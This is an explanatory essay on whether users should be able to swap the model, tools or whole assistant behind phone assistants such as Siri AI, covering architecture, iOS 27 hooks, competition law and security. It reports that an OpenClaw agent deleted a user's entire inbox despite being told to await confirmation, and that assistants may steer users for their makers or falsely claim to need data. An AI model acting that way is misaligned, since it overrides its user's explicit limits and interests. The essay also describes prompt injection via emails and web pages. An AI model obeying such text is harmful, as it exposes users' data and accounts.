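# Should users be able to swap the model or tools behind their personal assistant?

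## The parts of a personal assistant and what it means to swap them

A personal assistant is software that takes a user's requests in ordinary language and answers them, or acts on them, across the user's apps and data. Siri on Apple's devices and Gemini on Android phones are the ones most people carry. Older assistants mostly matched the user's words against a list of commands. Current ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, plan and pick functions to run. Few companies make every piece of such an assistant themselves. The platform owner, the company that controls the operating system, may get its language model from a model supplier and its web results from a search company, and the app that sends a message may belong to another company.

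A user could therefore, in principle, keep most of an assistant and replace one piece. People disagree about whether users should have that freedom, and about who should be responsible for the harm when a replacement fails. Some want users to choose freely. Others want one company to supply the whole assistant and take responsibility for all of it, and those in between would allow rival parts that have passed certification. Much depends on which piece a person has in mind, because "choosing your own AI" can mean anything from sending one question to ChatGPT to giving another company's software free access to the whole phone.

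### What is inside

The user opens a personal assistant with a button or a wake word, such as "Hey Siri". The orchestrator then plans the task, chooses the model and tools, and passes data between them. The model only takes in text (or images and sound) and produces more text, which may be an answer for the user or a structured instruction to run a tool. A tool is an outside function, such as sending a message or making a payment. When the task needs facts that the model lacks, the assistant fetches them from a retrieval backend, which is a search index or database, before it answers. Most assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. The operating system enforces permissions, the rules about which programs may read the mail, use the microphone or send a text.

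Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple announced in June 2026, is a useful example because Apple has publicly named most of its parts. Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that draws on two components running entirely on the device, an App Toolbox and the Spotlight index, which is a searchable catalogue of the user's own material. The models run partly on the device and partly on a set of Apple servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that the design of these servers keeps personal data out of reach of everyone, including Apple. A separate Siri app stores past conversations and syncs them between devices through iCloud. Outside apps connect through App Intents, a framework in which an app declares the actions it can perform.

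Even this assistant has more than one maker. In its announcement to developers on the same day, Apple (2026) described its models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Helping to build a model doesn't require running it, however, and Apple says the user's data stays on the device or on Apple's own servers.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user presses the side button of an iPhone and says, "Find the email about my flight and text my sister the arrival time." Apple has not published a step-by-step record of how such a request is handled, so the sequence below is the usual one for assistants that call tools, with Apple's statements added where they exist.

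First the phone turns speech into text, either by itself or with help from Apple's servers. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice from February 2026 that predates Siri AI, tells users to check their Siri settings to see which applies to them. It says Apple does not keep the audio unless the user opts in, but may keep transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier that is not linked to the user's account.

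The orchestrator then passes the text to the model together with a list of available tools. The model's only information at this point is that the user has a flight and a sister. Its first output is an instruction to search the mail. The Spotlight index is on the device, so the search discloses nothing to any company.

The search returns the airline's confirmation email, which typically contains the traveller's full name, the booking reference and the itinerary. The model needs that text to find the arrival time. If a model on the phone can do the job, the email stays there; otherwise the phone sends the text to a larger model on Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's privacy notice of September 2026, these servers process the data only to fulfil the request and then keep none of it, though Apple may record details such as the request's approximate size and how long it took. Users can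 export a log of what left the device. Reading the email is the step that matters most for the argument about swapping, because whoever runs the model handles the contents of a private email.

The assistant can check the web in case the plane is late, which sends a search service a query containing the flight number. Next, the assistant has to match "my sister" to a contact. Apple's February notice lists contact names and relationships among the data that a device may send to Apple. The model then writes the message, the operating system checks that the assistant is allowed to send it, and a messaging app delivers it. If that app is WhatsApp rather than Apple's Messages, WhatsApp's terms and privacy policy apply to the message from then on. The Siri app saves the whole exchange in its history.

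Suppose the sister then drives to the airport at the wrong hour. The index may have returned last year's booking, the model may have confused departure with arrival, or the web result may have been out of date. The email might also have contained a prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page, message or file that a model takes as an instruction. The sister can't tell these failures apart. If one company supplied every part, she at least knows where to complain, but several suppliers can each blame the others. In some fields, the law addresses this through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties.

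### Four kinds of swap

Delegation hands a single request to another company's assistant while the original assistant stays in charge. Model replacement keeps the assistant's own planning and tool calls but runs them on another company's model. Assistant replacement makes another company's whole assistant the one that the button or wake word opens. The last kind leaves the assistant and its model alone and replaces a tool or a retrieval backend. Under each of them, the flight request puts different companies in charge of different things:

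| Swap | Who plans the task | Who handles the email's text | Who sends the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apple | Apple, on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute | Apple's Messages |
| Delegation | Apple, until it hands the request over | Apple; also the other company if the user attaches the email | Apple's Messages, if the request comes back to Siri |
| Model replacement | The new model, following Apple's planning instructions | The new model's host | Apple's Messages, on the new model's instruction |
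| Assistant replacement | The new assistant | The new assistant's company, if it can reach the mailbox | The new assistant, if the system permits it |
| Tool or retrieval backend | Apple | Apple, plus the company behind a replaced mail search | The company behind the replaced messaging app |

Delegation is the only one of these that Apple offers for models inside Siri, and only with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the June test version of iOS 27, the Siri app started with Siri, but a user could hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and pick ChatGPT instead (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, sets out the data terms as they stood before iOS 27. The extension is off until the user enables it. OpenAI then receives the request, any attachments, and some context such as time zone, device type and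 language. Apple hides the user's internet address but passes on a rough location.

For a user without a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not store the request (unless a law requires it) or train models on it. For a user who has signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and the company may log the request and train on it.

This arrangement works poorly for the flight request. ChatGPT receives the sentence but nothing from the mailbox, so the user has to find the email and attach it, which is the chore they wanted to avoid. Delegation suits questions that need general knowledge and little personal data.

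### The hooks in iOS 27

In September 2026, a developer who goes by pdfu found two further mechanisms in iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate. Both are private interfaces, which are system functions that Apple has not opened to outside developers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026), one of them, Model Delegation, lets Anthropic's Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT already does.

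*Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the German Apple news site ifun.de, gives a fuller account. In pdfu's demonstration, the user asks Claude for a reminder. Claude interprets the request and returns it to Siri, which creates the reminder. Claude also produces a CSV spreadsheet by itself, which Siri cannot do. In this form of delegation, Claude can hand work back to Siri, so with the flight request it could presumably have Siri search the mail and send the text message. The demonstration involved only a reminder and a spreadsheet, so it doesn't show whether Claude would then receive the contents of the email.

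The other hook allows model replacement in the strict sense. A component that Apple labels an "inference provider" lets another model replace Siri's own server model, and pdfu used it to substitute OpenAI's GPT-5.6. As Nicolas describes it, GPT-5.6 received Siri's planner prompt (Apple's standing instructions for planning tasks) and the definitions of the available tools, and could trigger system actions. The results it received could include personal data. Siri then presented the answer in its own window and voice.

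TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) describes the division of labour slightly differently, saying that the outside model processes a task and Siri executes it. The two accounts are consistent, with the model issuing the instruction and Apple's software carrying it out.

With model replacement, the flight request would work from end to end, and the text of the email would go to whichever company hosts the new model. Apple's promises about Private Cloud Compute concern Apple's servers, so the user would depend on that company's terms instead. The user would also have fewer reminders of the change, because the familiar voice would still read out the answer, whereas with the ChatGPT option they pick another company by name. A platform owner could label the answers, and iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’* mentions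 the possibility of a different voice for each model.

One developer's demonstration proves that the interface exists and works with another model, but not that Apple means to offer it to users. A company might build such an interface just to compare models in its own testing. TechSpot noted that Apple had not confirmed any arrangement with OpenAI for this use.

### Replacing the whole assistant, or only a tool

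iDrop News draws the line between a different model that answers through Siri and a different assistant in Siri's place, and suggests that the latter is possible only in Japan. There Apple lets users assign the iPhone's side button to another company's voice app. Android has long had a setting for the default assistant app. A default is the option that applies unless the user changes it, and regulators sometimes require a choice screen, which makes the user pick among rival services before one becomes the default.

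An assistant that takes over the button from Siri brings its own orchestrator, model and memory, but it still needs access to the mailbox and the messaging function, and it does not get Siri's stored conversations. Historically, iPhone apps have had no general access to Apple's Mail, and they could fill in a text message but not send it without a tap from the user. The new assistant might therefore open immediately but fail at the first step of the flight request, unless the user had separately connected it to an email account. These limits reflect a lack of interoperability, which is the ability of a rival's product to use the same system functions as the platform owner's own product. Interoperability largely determines how well a replacement assistant works, but it hardly matters when only the model is replaced, because the new model inherits Siri's access.

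Swapping a tool is the most ordinary change. Users already do it when they tell Siri to send their arrival time by WhatsApp, and they can choose in settings which apps Siri may work with. Retrieval is less open. Apple has announced that outside developers can add their apps' material to the Spotlight index, but that is different from letting users replace the index with another company's.

Tools become interchangeable on a large scale when they share a protocol. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten assistants to a hundred tools can take up to a thousand connectors. With one, each assistant and each tool needs a single adapter, 110 in all. The maker of a tool runs a small program, an MCP server, and the assistant connects to it as a client. On request, the server returns a list of its tools,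 each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. A messaging tool might accept a recipient and a text. The orchestrator gives the model this list, the model produces a call with the inputs filled in, and the client forwards the call to the server and brings back the result. If the user changes messaging services, the new server supplies a new list and nobody has to reprogram the assistant. The protocol standardises the form of the exchange but not the quality of the tools, so two mail-search tools can accept the same inputs and return different emails. Apple supports MCP in Xcode 27, its program for writing software, but apps connect to Siri AI through Apple's own App Intents.

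### What Apple has opened so far

Apple's plan to open Siri to rivals predates the September find. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that iOS 27 would give competing services the kind of access ChatGPT already had. When the system reached users in September, the "Ask…" menu on the Mac still listed only ChatGPT. But Apple's privacy notice from that week refers to "Apple Intelligence Extensions" in the plural, without naming ChatGPT, which suggests that delegation to other companies is the nearer of the two prospects.

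In November, the test version of iOS 27.3 let developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI (Hardy, 2026, *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*). A third-party app that Siri can operate is a new tool and does not change the model. *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026), published on 22 November, lists a redesigned Health app, new Apple Watch features and improvements to Siri AI among the main additions, but not a choice of model. None of this coverage indicates that Apple has opened either hook to users. Apple held Siri AI back from iPhones and iPads at launch in the European Union, whose Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets duties for very large platforms, called gatekeepers.

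Developers can already swap the models and tools inside their apps, but iPhone owners cannot swap the model inside Siri. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says that developers can build on Apple's models, Claude, Gemini or any other model that conforms to Apple's protocol, and can exchange models, tools and instructions mid-session.

In a 2025 poll of readers of the Apple news site 9to5Mac, two thirds said "absolutely" to choosing their own chatbot in place of Siri, and a further 15% leaned that way (Lovejoy, 2026, *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI*). People who vote in polls on an Apple news site are probably keener to have that choice than most iPhone owners.

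### Products that already let the user choose

Outside the phone's built-in assistant, choice of model is common. The Brave browser offers model replacement in its sidebar assistant, Leo, where users pick from a menu of models or connect their own. Firefox has a similar-looking chatbot sidebar, but it is closer to assistant replacement because users select a whole service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and use that company's product inside the browser. Both sidebars have little access to the rest of the device.

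Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling lights, heating and locks, has an assistant that can also operate those devices. The user chooses which model interprets spoken commands, such as one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or one that runs on a computer in the house. The user decides in a separate setting which devices the assistant may control. A household can exclude the front door lock and then change models without having to exclude it again.

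OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with whichever model the user connects to it. It could handle the whole flight request if the user has given it the mailbox and a way to send messages. The user chooses the parts, grants the permissions and judges whether the combination is sound, all of which Apple does for Siri. OpenClaw's licence provides the software "as is", without a warranty, so the project has promised nothing to a user whose sister drives to the airport at the wrong hour.

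## The case for letting users choose

Home Assistant and OpenClaw suit people willing to build their own assistant. Supporters of free choice want every phone owner to have the same freedom without having to build anything. Some are competition economists, who fear that Apple and Google will dominate assistants because they control the phones. Others are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who worry more about whose interests an assistant serves. There is also a practical argument for choice, because people want different things from a model and any supplier can fail.

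### One phone, four points of control

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a July working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) begins with the fact that most people carry only one phone, which economists call single-homing. Someone can have accounts with three chatbot companies, but all three have to reach her through the same phone, and one company decides what software on that phone may do. An assistant depends on that company for invocation (how the user calls it up), context (the data it can read), actions (what it can do in other apps) and computing resources on the phone.

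Her examples come from Android before the European Commission's July 2026 decision on opening it to rivals. Long-pressing the home button opened Google's own tools and let them view the screen. "Hey Google" worked at any time because dedicated hardware detected the phrase, and Google didn't let other developers use that hardware. Only the default assistant could search the central store of data from the user's apps, and Android allowed only one default at a time. Only Gemini could use the channels for operating other apps, and Google reserved the small on-device model for its own services.

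In the flight example, a rival without the home button has to wait for the user to find and open an app. Without context it can't find the airline's email, and without actions it can't send the text message. If it can't compute on the phone, it has to send the email to a server, which takes longer and exposes more data. Scott Morton concedes that the foreclosure "is not absolute", because a user with some technical skill can install a rival as an ordinary app, but she thinks such an app is "unlikely to be successful in the marketplace".

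The four are not equally important, however. Context and actions determine whether the flight request succeeds. Computing on the phone matters less to an assistant that does its work in the cloud, and Scott Morton herself says relying on the cloud is a workable strategy for makers of cheaper phones.

Apple often replies that opening its system would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton thinks the facts about Siri AI "effectively demolish" that argument, because users themselves are asking for a product that reads their email, Apple has already let Google in by building on Gemini, and a platform owner can set standards for companies that want access. The point about Google is weak if Apple's account is right that Google helped build the models but never receives users' data. The point about standards is better, but it means that users' freedom to choose depends on someone checking the companies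 that want access.

### Acting before the market tips

A market tips when one company's lead reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. This could happen with assistants. The assistant with the best access to the phone would attract the most users, and their requests and corrections would help its maker improve the model. The better model would attract more users, leaving rivals with less to learn from. Google can also survive a long period of losses more easily than younger companies.

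Scott Morton believes Google won search in a similar way, by paying for default placement. American and European authorities then spent more than a decade trying to repair the damage, and she thinks they largely failed. She concludes that it is "far preferable to prevent market power from forming."

She also expects founders and investors to prefer Europe if European law guarantees access to phones. American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU companies receive 6%, according to figures she takes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Her expectation is speculative, because an access rule in Europe helps an American company that sells to Europeans as much as it helps a local one.

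Her own paper contains the best evidence against haste. She writes that competition in AI services today is arguably "more robust" than competition in search was when Google signed its first exclusive contracts, and she names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI among Google's competitors. She also says it is unclear whether or how Google will try to shut them out.

But most of that rivalry is between chatbots, which people open in an app or a browser to ask a question. A company can do well in that business without access to the phone's mail or messages, but it needs that access to build an assistant that can handle the flight request. Assistants can therefore face very little competition even when chatbots compete fiercely.

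The feedback loop is the weaker part of the argument. Scott Morton says only that Google "may learn" from its users, and she gives no estimate of how much a phone assistant's traffic improves a model. Rivals collect plenty of conversations through their own apps and websites, but they probably lack a record of which actions succeed on real phones, and nobody outside these companies knows how valuable that record is. Today's rivalry therefore casts doubt on her warning that the market may tip "in the very near future", but it weakens her case for access much less.

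Without the urgency, the case for acting early depends on which mistake would be worse. If regulators wait and the market tips, Scott Morton expects another decade of litigation. If they open the phones and the market was never going to tip, platform owners will have done unnecessary engineering, and users may have lost something too. Apple held Siri AI back from European iPhones and blamed the DMA. Scott Morton thinks Apple probably won't want to wait long to offer it there, and may lose European market share if Android phones offer a choice of good assistants.

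### An assistant that works for its user

A company that supplies an assistant may also earn money from advertisers, shops or its own services, and it can have the assistant steer users towards them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) uses the term "platform agents" for assistants that large platforms control, "acting on their behalf, and following their business logic". It instead recommends agent advocates, which users control and which have no competing obligations to a platform.

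Steering can be very hard to notice. According to *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026), the decisions that matter most are which options the assistant considers, which it leaves out and which provider it picks by default. Over a long task, these "small biases accumulate". Suppose an assistant buying headphones chooses which shops to search, which products to compare, the seller, the delivery service and the payment method. If each of these five choices adds 2% to the price, the buyer pays about 10% more, and no single step looks suspicious. A more capable model makes the problem worse because it is better at pursuing whatever goal its owner has set.

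All of this is reasoning from incentives. Measurements of how often Siri or Gemini steers people towards its owner's services would make it much stronger.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, turn the idea into a rule that a person who may use a website should ordinarily be able to send an assistant to use it for her. They compare the assistant to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient, using the patient's authority rather than their own. In their view, the user still holds the right to use the site and is only exercising it in a different way.

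One objection is that subscribers usually can't lend their accounts to friends, so they shouldn't be able to lend them to an assistant either. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas an assistant would not. That answer works for the software but less well for its maker, which could profit from the data that passes through its servers. Pattison and colleagues address this by limiting the assistant's authority, so that it acts without the user's authorisation if it gathers training data for its maker while running an errand.

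Under this proposal, the right comes with duties. Assistants should identify themselves, and websites should disclose how they treat assistants. A website may restrict assistants only in response to a concrete risk. The restriction must address that risk and be the mildest measure available, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. A website may restrict assistants because of server load or fraud, but not to protect a company's competitive position.

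Pattison and colleagues acknowledge the risks. Platforms have told them that an assistant answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. Programs that harvest training data, which by one estimate produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed assistants in 2025, could pose as personal assistants. More assistants also mean more targets for fraud and prompt injection, and people with weaker assistants may lose out in negotiations with people who have stronger ones. They therefore support access only for assistants that have authenticated credentials, stay within the user's instructions and owe the user a duty of loyalty. Most of these safeguards do not yet exist, so their position is closer to conditional access than to unrestricted choice.

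Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, think platforms will struggle to keep assistants out, whatever the rules are, because an assistant can use the same buttons and forms as a person. On WebArena, a set of test tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for humans. If any assistant can operate any service, people can leave a service without losing their data or contacts.

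They too list the dangers. A malicious web page can trick an assistant into disclosing passwords. An assistant that moves data between services can drop or invent a field without anyone noticing. The lock-in may also move to the assistant, because a company whose assistant has enough users gains bargaining power over every shop and service it deals with, and may favour the ones that pay.

That last risk is serious for the loyalty argument. ChatGPT and Claude also belong to companies with investors and commercial partners, so a user who picks one of them over Siri has to worry about a different company's interests. Freedom to choose lets her leave an assistant she discovers is disloyal, but it doesn't make the next one loyal, which is why Pattison and colleagues also want a legal duty.

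### Fit, and a way out

Models differ in ways that matter to users, such as how well they handle Estonian and whether they require a subscription. A household that wants to keep its data at home can run a small model on its own computer, as Home Assistant allows, and accept worse answers. Models also differ in which requests they refuse and how they treat contested moral and political questions. A platform owner that picks a single model makes those choices for everyone.

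More choice also gives users more ways to choose badly. Scott Morton gives the example of someone who picks an assistant designed to run on the phone itself but owns a cheap phone that isn't powerful enough. She expects users to learn which assistants suit which devices, and thinks the variety is good for innovation.

Users also need to be able to switch suppliers when one raises its prices, changes its privacy terms or has an outage. Marro and Torr mention automatic failover, in which software switches to another provider when the first one fails. In an assistant, the orchestrator would send the request and the list of tools to a second model if the first did not answer in time.

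They also warn that small changes in wording or interface can alter how a model behaves, and that replacing a model can cause failures elsewhere in the system. A backup that nobody has tested with the same tools might text the wrong person. A user who switches for good and cannot take her history along also has to teach the new assistant everything again.

### Where other companies block the choice

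The company behind an app can limit which assistant people use, just as the company behind a phone can, and Meta did so with WhatsApp. After Meta changed its terms for businesses on the app, the European Commission became concerned that rival AI assistants could no longer operate there, which would leave users with only Meta's own. Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered it to restore free access during an antitrust investigation. Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the Commission, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

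The Commission has since published its full decision. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that paid access was good enough. Pattison and colleagues would accept technical strain as a reason for a restriction, but Meta would still have to prove that strain. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

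Amazon tried to keep Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, from shopping on its site for users. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling. In March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from the site, but an appeals court put the ban on hold.

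On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case goes back to the lower court.

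The reasoning is very close to what Pattison and colleagues had proposed three weeks earlier, but the ruling is narrow. The court found that Amazon is unlikely to win under two hacking laws. The ruling does not oblige Amazon to make its site work with assistants, and websites can still sue over breaches of their terms of service. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2004, in a case about Verizon's telephone network, that American companies have no general duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept that and ask for new legislation. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of a bill on access for AI agents in June 2026.

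In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, alleging a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and chatbots (Reuters, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI denied this and said their arrangement was never exclusive. On 14 September 2026, the Musk companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple, and nobody has disclosed the terms (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026). The claims against OpenAI continue, and the judge has refused to let OpenAI see the settlement (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The settlement leaves open whether a phone maker may favour one chatbot inside an assistant such as Siri.

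European law could also apply to the same conduct. Constantin points out that the DMA lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, though the Commission has never designated one. Scott Morton thinks Apple has a duty to open up anyway, because the Commission has designated iOS and Siri relies on iOS functions.

OpenAI said in a filing in the Texas case that the ChatGPT extension in Siri had performed dramatically worse than expected, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has a good reason to say so, since it is accused of gaining an unfair advantage from that placement. If the claim is true, placement on the phone may matter less than Scott Morton believes, or, equally, delegation may be a poor kind of placement because ChatGPT never received the user's mail or any power to act.

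### Which kinds of swap the case requires

To satisfy the competition argument, users must be able to replace the whole assistant with one that has the same access to the phone as the platform owner's. Delegation is not enough, because the original assistant decides what to hand over. Model replacement would give other model suppliers some business, but Apple would still own the button, the tools and the relationship with the user, and could change the terms at any time. Scott Morton argues that if Gemini models can use certain functions of the iPhone, competing models must be able to use them too. But a rival could use that access in its own assistant, so this doesn't require letting users replace the model inside Siri.

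The need for a loyal assistant supports the same conclusion. Even with another company's model inside Siri, Apple could steer users towards its own services through the planning instructions and list of tools it gives the model. A loyal assistant also has to reach the shops and messaging apps its user already uses, so the disputes over Amazon and WhatsApp matter as much to this argument as anything on the phone.

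Someone who only wants an assistant with better Estonian or different values needs much less. Replacing the model would be enough, and so would delegating a question that involves no personal data. These arguments give the least support to letting users replace a single tool or search service, although doing so helps when that part has failed.

The best argument for being able to swap models quickly is that the assistant can keep working when one model fails, but the user doesn't have to make the swap. Apple could keep a second model in reserve for Siri, test it with the same tools and switch to it during an outage without asking users.

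## The case for one company answering for the whole assistant

A user who leaves the backup model to Apple trusts Apple to test it, connect it and repair it when it fails. Many people would accept the same arrangement for the entire assistant. They don't want to compare models or study permission screens, and if a text message goes to the wrong person, they want one company to call.

Apple (2026) made the fullest public case for having one company answer for the whole assistant on 13 May 2026, in a 38-page response to a European Commission consultation. The Commission had drafted measures on how Google should open Android to rival assistants under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple concedes in a footnote that the measures "have no legal impact on Apple". But iOS is subject to the same article of the DMA, and Apple warns the Commission in the same footnote against applying such measures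 to the iPhone. Apple was criticizing the draft measures, and the Commission adopted its final decision in July.

### What an assistant needs and how it can fail

The draft would have let any Android app have its own wake word. Once called, the app would receive microphone audio, a screenshot and information about the other open apps, and could display its own content on top of them. It could also search a central store of data from the user's apps, read notifications, contacts and text messages, and operate other apps by imitating the user's taps. A rival assistant needs much of this for the flight request.

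Apple objects that criminals want the same functions. When a user opens her banking app, a malicious app could copy its look from a screenshot, lay a fake login page over the real one and collect her password. Apple cites a trojan that targeted more than 1,000 banking apps with such fake pages in 2022. iOS prevents this by not letting any app draw over another. It also keeps each app in a sandbox, where it cannot see or control other apps, so an attacker who takes over one app can do only limited damage. An assistant that can act in every app is useful because it can reach outside its sandbox, but that access would also let an attacker who took it over do more damage.

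Language models add to the danger because nobody can test everything they might do. An ordinary app follows fixed code, but an assistant's model determines its actions as it runs. It can misread an instruction or obey a prompt injection. Apple describes a February 2026 incident in which OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a Meta director who had explicitly told it to wait for her confirmation. Apple also cites a study in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable to prompt injection.

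These dangers are real, but they also apply to Siri AI, which runs on a language model, reads email from strangers and can send messages. Apple's evidence about models therefore supports strict limits on every assistant. To justify special limits on rivals, Apple has to show that it can control its own assistant in ways that nobody could control a rival's.

### Why Apple wants the operating system in charge

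Apple answers that only the operating system can restrict every app at once. OpenAI can build safeguards into ChatGPT, but they don't cover the other apps on the phone, and they may fail if an attacker hijacks ChatGPT itself. The operating system controls which programs may read the mail or switch on the microphone, and it can refuse a request regardless of the model's output. It can also apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the data its task requires. For the flight request, that is one email rather than the whole mailbox.

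The operating system also allocates battery power and processor time. Apple cites research in which listening for the wake word used about half of the processor's time on an Amazon Echo, and it expects several assistants listening at once to drain a phone's battery. That worry seems overstated, because under the draft, the capacity of the phone's listening chip could limit how many assistants listen at once.

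Apple is right that the operating system has to enforce the limits, but that doesn't mean the company that owns the operating system should also set them. The Commission could set the conditions for reading a mailbox and leave Android to enforce them. The DMA already allows platform owners to take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the system, so much of the dispute is about who decides what is necessary.

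Apple compares the platform owner to a referee whom the Commission wants to remove from the pitch, but Apple also competes with the companies it would referee. It has a strong reason to keep iPhones safe, because it sells them on privacy and would lose customers after a scandal. It also gains if Siri is the only assistant that works properly. Turning down a rival can serve both purposes, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

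Competition authorities have faced this problem with Apple before. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising smartphone markets, alleging that it uses privacy and security as an "elastic shield" for its business interests. Apple denies the charges. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency, the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority accepted the privacy aim but found that Apple had made the process needlessly complicated for other companies' apps and easier for its own. These cases are good reasons not to make Apple the only judge of the risks, but neither shows that it is wrong about assistants, and many security researchers share its worries.

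### What a consent screen can't do

The Commission's draft relied heavily on asking the user for permission. Apple argues that a tap on "Allow" is worth very little here, and this is the best-supported part of its submission.

The case for one company draws on a survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, who asked 205 people to decide what data AI agents could use. No participant gave appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% gave too many. When an agent falsely claimed to need certain data, 78.2% believed it and agreed. In another survey, 120 people answered permission requests from augmented-reality apps and often confused access to the camera with access to their stored photos. These permissions are simpler than letting an assistant read the screen and act in other apps for months.

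The draft also gave developers considerable control over how users were asked for consent. Developers could explain their use of data in their own words, ask for consent inside their own app and "coach" the user through the screens, while Google had to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts". Apple points out that scammers coach their victims similarly. It would prefer regular reminders, since users may forget what they agreed to months earlier.

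Consent also covers only the person who gives it. In the flight example, the new assistant may receive the sister's phone number and years of her messages, though nobody has asked her. An attacker who takes over the assistant could write to everyone in the contact list under the user's name. Apple compares relying on individual consent for such risks to letting a driver decide whether the car should have brakes.

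Apple overstates its case when it says the draft left user consent as the only safeguard, because a few pages later it complains about the kind of vetting the draft did allow. Apple relies on consent too, since the ChatGPT extension in Siri works only if the user has turned it on. Apple could fairly reply that users can understand sending one question to ChatGPT much more easily than opening up their whole phone.

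The people in Wu's survey made poor decisions, but a platform owner wouldn't necessarily make better ones for them. The owner might also use the warnings to scare people away from competitors. In April 2025, a federal judge in California found that Apple had done roughly this by designing a full-screen warning to deter people from buying outside its App Store. Some of the more modest remedies don't require giving Apple a veto. For example, an independent body could write the text of the screens and check whether an assistant needs the data it requests.

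### Who gets access, and who is responsible

Under the draft, Google would have had to open these functions to "all apps" for "all use cases". Apple gives the example of a simple game that asks for continuous use of the microphone or control of other apps. Apple wants developers to show that they need such access before they get it, whereas under the draft they would have had access unless Google could justify refusing it.

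Google could have vetted developers only if a neutral third party did the checking, the same checks applied to Google's own services, and developers could take a refusal to an independent dispute body. The vetting could also have covered only apps from Google's Play Store. Apple's objection to that last condition is convincing, because an app from a website could use the same functions and do the same harm without passing any check.

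Apple's objection to independent vetting is central to the case for a single supplier. Apple asks who is to blame if an independent body approves a harmful app: the body, the developer or the platform owner. British regulators call this the "many hands" problem. A single supplier avoids it and can also find faults more easily. Suppose the sister drives to the airport at the wrong hour. If three companies built the index, the orchestrator and the messaging app, each may find that its own part worked as designed. A company that built all three can test them together and repair whichever one failed.

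Apple also complains of free-riding. Rivals would get free use of functions that took the platform owner years to build, and they would "bear little responsibility if things go wrong". Users would blame Google because they see its name on the phone.

Apple writes that regulators and users hold the platform owner accountable. That is a fair description of how people assign blame, but Apple is vague about what taking responsibility involves. It does not offer to compensate anyone for what an assistant does, and its iOS licence has long capped the company's total liability to a user at $250, except where the law requires more for personal injury. A user with one supplier therefore knows whom to blame but may still bear most of the loss herself.

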